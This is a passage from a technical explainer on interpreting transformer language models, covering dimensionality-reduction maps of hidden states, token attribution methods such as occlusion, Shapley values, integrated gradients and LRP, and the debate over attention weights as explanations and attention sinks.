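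Over the whole dataset, words that the model took to refer to the same person were closer together in the last layers than other words were. Lal and colleagues measured these distances on the t-SNE maps instead of between the full hidden states, so some of the change from layer to layer may come from the maps. Repeating the measurement on the full hidden states would show whether it does.

In T3-Vis, each dot stands for a whole text. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) report that researchers used it to study a BERT-based model that sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Misclassified texts far from the correctly classified ones often had a wrong label in the dataset. Those inside a cluster were more likely to be real errors by the model. For example, the model filed a text about jobs in Michigan under sport because the list of jobs included "hockey player" and "football player".

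Li and colleagues also demonstrated T3-Vis to 20 researchers. Some expected it to be more useful for classification, where the texts form clearer clusters, and some worried about how much information the reduction to two dimensions loses.

Almost all of these demonstrations use English. An early exception is the tool in *Multilingual, Multi-scale and Multi-layer Visualization of Intermediate Representations* (Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2019), built partly to study a system that translates between English, Spanish and French. The system has a separate encoder and decoder for each language, but training pushes them all to use a common vector space. The tool plots 130 sentences in all three languages with UMAP, and selecting a sentence shows its translations and their tokens. If the common space works, a sentence and its translations should lie close together.

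A second view shows all six decoder layers side by side and draws lines between the translations that are furthest apart. Layers 4 and 5 seemed to group translations best, which Escolano and colleagues took as a hint that these layers carry more of the meaning. They judged this from the spread of the dots on each map, although UMAP does not preserve distances reliably enough to compare layers this way. (Younes later used UMAP to compare Arabic and English.)

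### What the maps distort

A t-SNE map with two clearly separate clusters can come from data that barely has clusters, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For each point i, t-SNE divides a total share of 1 among all other points j according to their distance d from i:

share of j = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point i. t-SNE then moves the dots on the map until the shares calculated from their positions match the original shares as closely as possible.

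t-SNE's formula is a softmax of negative squared distances, so only the differences between squared distances matter, as with the scores behind attention weights. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. Points in the other cluster are three times as far away as points in the same one. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109, which makes points in the other cluster only 4% further away. The softmax shares are unchanged, so t-SNE can produce exactly the same map for both datasets.

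t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. T3-Vis offers its projection view as a way to find a dataset's outliers, but an odd text may appear in the middle of a cluster. A few badly placed points can also blur a real pattern. Adding 220 artificial points to the vectors of 2,225 BBC articles roughly halved a standard measure of how clearly the map separated the five topics. In preliminary tests, UMAP shared several of these weaknesses but was less sensitive to a single added point.

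PCA does not exaggerate small differences, but it discards everything outside its two directions, so tokens with very different vectors can appear at the same point. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) concludes that PCA is less suitable than t-SNE or UMAP for finding clusters. It also finds that researchers often interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances. VisBERT uses PCA to show clusters, though van Aken and colleagues report that the groups corresponded to those found by a separate clustering algorithm.

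According to *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025), the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart typically grows with the number of points. No two-dimensional map can do this for most large datasets, even with better software. It is safer to check a cluster on a map against distances between the full vectors before relying on it.

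### Turning hidden states into words

Newer tools decode hidden states into vocabulary words instead of using the map. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier hidden state, which shows the token the model would predict at that point. *InTraVisTo* (2025) presents a tool that uses this method. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, add a slider for stages of training, so users can see how each layer's predictions develop. Their tool includes three multilingual collections of training stages.

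The logit lens shows what a model would predict next from a hidden state, which can differ from what that state represents. *LatentLens* (2026) shows this difference in models that process both images and text. For a piece of an image that showed the word "couch", the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations, while LatentLens gave "couch". Much like exBERT's corpus search, LatentLens finds the most similar hidden states among tokens from ordinary text.

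The old problems with similarity persist. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that LatentLens often returns subwords, which researchers must expand to whole words to interpret them. A small fraction of the matches were blank spaces, despite high cosine similarity.

Other methods train a language model to describe hidden states in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts hidden states from one model into another model's input, along with a question such as what text came before. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence poorly predicts whether its answer is right.

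*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

This gives the description a test that exBERT's histograms lack, but a description can pass and still contain false statements. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions contain false claims about the input text, and that further training does not reduce the rate. Readers can believe these claims more easily because sentences are easier to read than dots.

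### Information that the model does not use

Even an accurate reading of a hidden state shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the right answer from the model's final hidden state. In one condition it succeeded 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

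The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. It uses patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another input to see whether the output changes. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching them changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count.

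The same doubt applies to the "escape" example. The search suggests that verb information is present at layer 9, but BERT might not use it to fill in the blank. Testing this would mean changing or removing the information and checking whether the predictions change. Layer 9 may not be the best place to intervene, though. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is easiest to see are not necessarily those where intervening changes it most.

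## How do tools score the importance of each token?

Tools calculate importance scores starting from a chosen model output, such as a classifier's score for "favourable", instead of from the model's hidden states. Different methods can give the same word in the same sentence different scores, largely because each method compares the sentence with a different alternative.

### Removing words one at a time

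Occlusion, or leave-one-out, is the easiest method to follow. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define it as

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where x is the text and f(x) is the target value. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "Superb, brilliant acting, but a dull plot" a score of 2.0, and any score above 0 means favourable. These numbers are invented.

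| Word removed | Score of the remaining text | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Superb | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| brilliant | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| acting | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| but | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| a | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| dull | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| plot | 2.1 | −0.1 |

"Dull" counts heavily against the favourable label, as expected, but no single word seems to account for that label. "Superb" and "brilliant" each score close to zero because when one is removed, the other still supports the label. If removing both lowers the score to −1.4, the pair contributes 3.4, more than twice as much as "dull" subtracts.

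Occlusion can also count the same effect several times. You et al. give the example of a model that multiplies its inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so each input scores 24, and the scores add up to 72. The same overcounting can happen in a text when a phrase only works as a whole.

To occlude a token, a program can delete it, replace it with [MASK], or stop the other tokens from attending to it. You and colleagues use the last method. The altered input may be unlike any text in the model's training data, so part of the score may reflect the unusual gap rather than the token's importance. Occlusion also needs one run of the model for each token, plus one for the full text, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs and large models.

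### Trying many combinations

Shapley values deal with redundant words by removing them in many combinations. The method starts from an empty text and adds the words one by one, recording how much each changes the target. It repeats this for every possible order:

score of i = average over all orders of [f(earlier words and i) − f(earlier words)]

With the other five words kept in place, adding "Superb" first raises the score from −1.4 to 1.8, a gain of 3.2. Adding it when "brilliant" is already present raises the score from 1.9 to 2.0, a gain of only 0.1. The average gain for "Superb" is 1.65, and the same calculation gives 1.75 for "brilliant". These averages sum to 3.4, the total gain from adding both words.

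The full calculation covers every order in which the words can be added, which is 5,040 orders for seven words and a 65-digit number for 50. Shapley-value sampling therefore averages over a random selection of orders. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that each order still takes about one model run per word. At that rate, 25 orders of a 50-word text take about 1,250 runs. They also suspect that using texts with some words missing distorts the scores.

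LIME instead makes random copies of the text with some words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, according to *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023). If zᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

over all the copies. Each wᵢ is the importance score of a word, and π(z) usually gives more influence to copies that are closer to the original. For "Superb" and "brilliant", the four possible copies would again give 1.65 and 1.75 if all of them counted equally. With more words, LIME and Shapley values generally differ. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME that chooses π so that the weights estimate Shapley values.

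LIME is slow because it runs the model on many copies of the text, each with different words removed. It chooses which words to remove at random, so its scores vary from run to run, especially on long texts, where the copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Using more copies makes the scores steadier but takes longer.

### Following the slope

Gradient methods avoid all these runs. The gradient is the slope of the target: how fast it would change if an input number increased slightly. After one ordinary run, a single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all input numbers at once. A token enters BERT as 768 numbers, so it has 768 slopes. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the results:

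score of token i = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ

Lee (2022) explains in lecture slides that this approximates the effect of setting the token's numbers to zero, much as occlusion does. The approximation would be exact if the model were linear, but transformers are far from linear. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) names the attention heads and normalisation steps as the main reasons a transformer's gradients are unreliable for this purpose.

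Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model whose output rises with its input x until it reaches 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Redundant words can cause the same problem. If "Superb" and "brilliant" are each enough to push a score to its ceiling, the slope for both words is close to zero when they appear together.

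Their solution, integrated gradients, measures the slope along the whole way from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing here", to the actual input x:

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. The integral is the average slope along that line. In the example, the input goes from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

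This score matches the rise in output from 0 to 1. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up slopes at several steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. Users can check whether they have taken enough steps by comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′).

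The choice of baseline can determine the result. In the example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1.5 puts the whole path on the flat part, and the score drops from 1 to 0. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. However, no real word has that vector, so it never appeared in training. They also advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is near zero. If a classifier gives an empty text 1.5 and a review 2.0, the token scores explain only the 0.5 difference.

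*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* notes that occlusion, LIME and the Shapley methods also depend on a baseline, because they need something to put in place of a missing word.

Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still score the same inputs differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness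 claims in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target value and divides it up layer by layer until it reaches the input. Each number in the network passes its share, called relevance, to the numbers that produced it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what number i contributed to number j in the next layer. If two numbers contributed 3 and 1 to a third, and the third has a relevance of 8, the first two receive 6 and 2. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The aim is for each layer's relevance to add up to the target value.

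This rule suits layers that multiply by fixed weights and add, but attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the text. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance only through the values, a variant now known as CP-LRP. In the earlier Brooklyn example, if the first number of the head's output has a relevance of 1, CP-LRP passes about 0.88 to the value of "is" and 0.12 to the value of "in", although "in" had the larger attention weight.

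CP-LRP thus ignores why "Brooklyn" attended to these tokens. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split relevance equally between the value and the attention weight, so "is" gets 0.44 for each. The relevance of the attention weights then continues back through softmax to the queries and keys. For softmax with inputs zᵢ and outputs aᵢ, the rule is

relevance of zᵢ = zᵢ · (Rᵢ − aᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

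Some relevance is lost at the softmax step because softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues assign that part of the result to a constant rather than to any token. Normalisation steps pass relevance on unchanged.

AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, whereas Achtibat and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP took too much to run on the larger language models. In their own tests, which remove tokens in order of importance, AttnLRP did better than every alternative they ran on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model from Meta.

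AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and a neuron in layer 17 that responded to texts about cold received a high score. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off that neuron and amplified one linked to sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

LRP scores can depend on how a programmer arranges the calculation. You and colleagues show this with the same product of 2, 3 and 4, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication as AttnLRP does:

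| Order of calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both orders give 24, and occlusion and integrated gradients would score them alike. A study by You and colleagues also compared LRP with occlusion in a BERT model that classified short film reviews. The correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, so the extra steps in AttnLRP made its scores less like those from occlusion.

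Implementations of LRP also differ. Early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues report that existing versions ignore each token's position, so the relevance scores no longer add up to the correct total.

### From 768 numbers to one colour

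Gradient methods produce 768 numbers per token, and a tool has to reduce them to one before it can colour the word. Suppose a token has only four numbers: 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.2. Their sum is 0.1, which suggests that the token hardly matters, but the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1.16, which suggests that it matters a lot. Using the length stops positive and negative values from cancelling out, but it loses the sign, which shows whether the token helped or hurt the target.

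Dropping the signs can make a picture misleading. In the review example, "dull" would have the darkest colour, and a reader might take it as the main reason for the favourable label.

Colours mean different things in different tools. LIT, a tool from Google's PAIR team, uses purple for unsigned scores and a scale from red (negative) to green (positive) for signed ones, according to PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text*. Braşoveanu and Andonie explain in *Visualizing Transformers for NLP* that red means positive and blue means negative in the SHAP library's charts. They complain that these charts lack a legend for some elements.

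Many tools also rescale each sentence's scores, for instance by dividing them by the largest. Scores of 1.5 and 0.3 then become 1 and 0.2, as do scores of 0.015 and 0.003. A sentence in which no word made much difference therefore looks just as colourful as one whose result depended on a single word. Completeness is also lost, because the scores no longer add up to a change in the target. Dividing by the total is riskier still when some scores are negative. The seven scores in the review example add up to −1.2, so dividing by that total would reverse every sign. It is safer to use one colour scale for all the sentences in a comparison and to print the target value beside each.

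Methods can also score different units. Gradient methods score the model's own tokens, while LIT's version of LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation. "Sylvain" would have four scores in the gradient row and one in the LIME row, which makes the rows hard to compare.

### Which tool offers what

| Tool | Ways of scoring tokens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, Shapley methods, LRP | A chosen output value, or the probability of a response |
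| LIT | Gradient length, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME | A chosen class, a numerical score or generated text |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Gradient of the loss | The loss for a label |
| ferret | Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP | A chosen class |
| Inseq | Gradients, attention, removal methods | The next token's probability, or a function the user supplies |
| AttViz | Each token's attention to itself | None |

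Captum, a programmers' library for PyTorch models, offers the widest choice of scoring methods. Its *API Reference* lists more than a dozen for inputs, and others for layers and neurons. LIT, by contrast, runs in a browser and shows several methods side by side.

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) was called the Language Interpretability Tool until it expanded to images and tables. It lets users choose which label to explain. In an example from PAIR's *Components and Features*, "this movie was terrible!", users can ask what supported the negative label or what would have supported the positive one. LIT can display labels for individual tokens, but it computes importance scores only for classification, regression and text generation. It offers Kernel SHAP only for tabular data.

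PAIR's tutorial shows how the methods can disagree. A model correctly labelled a review of an actress's performance as negative. Integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" positive scores, which would mean they supported the negative label, while LIME gave them small negative scores. When PAIR replaced the words with "actor" and "his", the prediction barely changed. For this review, the edit was a better test of whether gender affected the prediction than either set of scores.

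AllenNLP Interpret scores tokens using the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss for a label falls as the label's probability rises, so the two gradients have opposite signs. Braşoveanu and Andonie report that the tool handles reading comprehension and named entity recognition as well as text classification. The ferret library lets users run several methods on the same classifier and compare the results.

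### Scoring the prompt of a chatbot

A generative model produces a new token at every step, and each token could be a target. When the model produces the tenth token of its answer, the first nine are part of the input and can receive scores too. Inseq, a library for generative models, scores these earlier tokens by default for left-to-right models. For translation-style models, it scores only the source text unless the user asks for the earlier output too.

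Captum can score the prompt against a whole response, either one that the user supplies or one that the model generates. By default, according to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the target is the response's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(response) = Σₜ log P(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Users can choose the plain probability instead, which changes the scores. If removing a word halves a probability of 0.5, the plain probability falls by 0.25. If it halves a probability of 0.01, the fall is only 0.005. The log-probability falls by 0.69 in both cases because its change depends only on the proportion by which the probability falls.

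A score for the whole response can hide opposite effects. A prompt word that raises one output token's log-probability by 2 and lowers another's by 2 scores zero. Captum's occlusion and Shapley methods can also score each output token separately, but its LIME and Kernel SHAP methods can only score the full response. For long prompts, LIT's Sequence Salience view can group token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs.

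It often helps to ask why the model chose one token over another. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* gives the example of a model translating "I said hi to the manager" into Italian. The model strongly preferred the masculine "il" to the feminine "la" before "manager". Each token is scored by its contribution to the difference between the probabilities of "il" and "la", and the word "manager" itself scored highest. Anything in the sentence that raises both probabilities equally, such as the need for an article before the noun, cancels out.

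Inseq's *Step Functions* also includes the difference between logits, the raw scores before softmax, as a target. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) combines this target with AttnLRP to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. It traces the difference back through every layer to the input tokens, producing a score for each token and a graph of the route.

### Scores without a target

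AttViz (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) is an online tool that colours tokens by attention alone. For each head, it takes the weight that each token gives to itself, which is the diagonal of the attention table. It can then combine the heads by their mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation or entropy (a measure of how varied the values are). The score depends on which of these is used. If a token gives itself 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 in three heads, its mean is 0.35 but its maximum is 0.9.

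Škrlj and colleagues tried AttViz on a BERT model that sorted BBC news articles into five topics. In a passage about British homes and spending, "trillion" and "uk" had high values in some heads. The class probabilities, which AttViz displays above the text, were almost equal for business and politics. But the values aren't calculated for a particular class, so the colours can't show whether "uk" pointed towards business or politics. A token that attends mostly to itself takes in little from the others in that head, but that doesn't mean the classifier relied on it.

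The first token also stood out in most of the documents. Škrlj and colleagues suggest that it became important because BERT learnt to predict the next token in training, but BERT learns to fill in blanks. They also suggest that a first word can carry a lot of the meaning, which is possible. The first token may also be an attention sink, which would draw attention from every token, including itself.

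VISTA, a proposal from the IT services company Infosys, does not use the language model at all. Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, present it as a cheap way to show how tokens contribute to a model's predictions, with code in the company's own toolkit. It looks up each word in GloVe, an older collection of word vectors in which a word has the same 50 numbers in every context, and adds up the vectors. It then removes one word at a time and multiplies three measures:

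- how far the direction of the sum changes
- how much its length changes
- how large the word's own numbers are, with extra weight where they have the opposite sign to the sum

VISTA is fast because it doesn't run the language model it is meant to explain. A prompt therefore gets the same scores for every language model. Word order doesn't affect the scores, which at most show which words stand out in a sum of GloVe vectors. VISTA also needs a separate set of vectors for each language.

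Ahmed and colleagues report no experiments, and their formulas cannot produce the scores in their worked example. The direction score runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means that removing the word leaves a sum pointing away from the original one, which can happen only if the word contributes more in the original direction than the whole sentence does. Five of the seven words in the example score above 0.5, and the other two also contribute in that direction, so the seven contributions would add up to more than the whole sentence's, when they must equal it.

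Because VISTA multiplies the measures, it could also give "not" almost no colour in a sentence whose meaning the word reverses. Ahmed and colleagues say that "not" may score low on the first two measures and that the third makes up for this, but a product stays small when two of its factors are close to zero.

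## Do attention weights and importance scores explain a prediction?

A visualisation explains a prediction only if the model's output depended on what the visualisation highlights. Researchers call this faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which means that the visualisation looks reasonable to a person. For example, a heat map that highlights "dull" in a negative review is plausible even if the classifier didn't use the word.

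The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerns attention weights. It began in 2019 with experiments on English text, mostly classification.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected attention weights that explain a prediction to agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They also expected very different weights to produce a different prediction.

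Their main model was a BiLSTM, not a transformer. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight, and the weighted average of the hidden states goes to the classifier. Because the model has only one set of attention weights, right before the output, it should be an easy case for attention as an explanation.

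To check the first expectation, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings based on gradients and on leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler model: attention and gradients |
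|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

In the simpler model, each hidden state comes from one word alone, and attention agrees with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the BiLSTM's mixing of words was the problem. The attention weight at "waste" applies to a hidden state that may hold information about the whole review. Transformers also mix words, and do so in every layer.

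To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead, yet the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Random shuffling typically changed the output for that review by only 0.006.

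Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose a text has three words whose hidden states are worth 2, 2 and 0 points towards a score. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the classifier has one output number, so a great many sets of weights give the same result.

The diabetes notes were a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the note were decisive.

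Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either, and that a text may have several good explanations. They also considered whether unimportant words, whose ranking is close to random, had lowered the correlations. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because gradients and leave-one-out mostly agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

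### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial weights, because Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests, again with BiLSTMs and English text.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. Setting all attention weights equal lowered the F1 score on the diabetes notes from 0.775 to 0.706, but on AG News only from 0.964 to 0.960. If equal weights work almost as well, shuffling the weights will hardly matter, and the dataset can't show whether attention explains a prediction. The paper therefore dropped both of its news datasets, AG News and 20 Newsgroups.

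They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied a lot on diabetes notes with a negative label, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less impressive.

Next they trained a whole model to be the adversary, using the loss

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

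The first term measures how far the adversary's predictions ŷₐ are from those of the original model, ŷ_b. The second rewards attention weights that differ from the original ones, and λ sets how much this counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, the new ones all had to come from a single trained model. The adversary still matched the original F1 scores, while its attention weights differed from the original ones by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69.

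For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights hold useful information. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation and measured its F1 score.

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
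| The original BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on the anaemia dataset. So attention weights do capture some information about which words matter. But a model can reach the same predictions with quite different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against treating them as the one true explanation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

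### The dispute since 2019

Later work studied transformers but did not settle the question. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both 2019 positions rest mainly on experiments rather than mathematical analysis. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong. They compute an "efficient attention" that keeps only the parts of the attention matrix that affect the output, and report that these parts have a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

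*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review, repeats the objection that different attention weights can give nearly identical predictions. *In Transformer We Trust?*, another review from that year, calls raw attention an unreliable causal explanation.

A recent experiment shows that attention can influence an output and still mislead someone reading an attention map. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, studied language models that must choose one software tool from a list of descriptions in the prompt. The models chose wrongly in 198 of 900 tasks. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's description had received more attention than any other, against 21% expected by chance. Someone using the attention map to guess the model's choice would therefore have been wrong in most of these failures.

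Chen then raised the attention to the correct tool by adding 8 to its scaled query-key products before softmax. This fixed 91% of the failures but made about 3% of the previously correct choices wrong. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures.

Chen argues that Jain and Wallace's objection does not apply here, because changing the attention changed the choice. But the change was drastic (adding 8 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 3,000), and its effect doesn't make the original weights a good explanation. In most failures, those weights pointed to a tool that the model did not choose.

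### Attention sinks

In many BERT heads, most of the attention goes to tokens with no meaning of their own. For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Most inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given each [SEP] less than 1%. Early layers favoured [CLS], and the last layers favoured commas and full stops.

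Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] gave over 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the explanation that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other tokens to use, since it would then be expected to attend to many words.

*What Does BERT Look At?* favours the explanation that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", used when a head's function doesn't apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, the direct objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. The gradients fit this explanation. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to [SEP] made almost no difference to BERT's output.

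Attending to [SEP] can amount to doing nothing only if [SEP]'s value vector is close to zero. If "Brooklyn" has 80% of its attention on [SEP], the attention head multiplies that vector by 0.8 and adds it to the head's output for "Brooklyn", so a large vector would noticeably change the output.

### Weighting attention by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much each token offers. They wrote the output of an attention head for token i as a sum with one part for each token j:

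yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW^V + b^V) W^O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the model has mapped it back to full size. Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight with the length of the whole part:

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Suppose "Brooklyn" attends to just two tokens, and f(x) has only two numbers. The figures are invented.

| Token | Attention weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
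|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| in | 0.2 | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.0 |

BertViz would draw the line to [SEP] four times as heavy as the line to "in", but "in" adds two and a half times as much as [SEP] to the output, (1.04, 0.92).

BERT behaves much like this example. In nearly 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more attention [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), and its contribution to the output was generally small. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and vector lengths usually stayed within about 22% of the average for the head. The correction therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation.

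Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they received about as much attention. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected scores matched words with their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

The correction accounts for the length of each vector but not its direction. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their vectors are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), both score 2.5, but they cancel out and the head's output is zero. The scores also cover only one attention step and aren't tied to a particular prediction. They can show that "Brooklyn" took more from "in" than from [SEP], but not whether this helped the model label it as a location.

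### What causes sinks, and what they do

Attention sinks are also common in models very different from BERT. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and finds sinks in chatbots, image models and models that combine text with images. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads.

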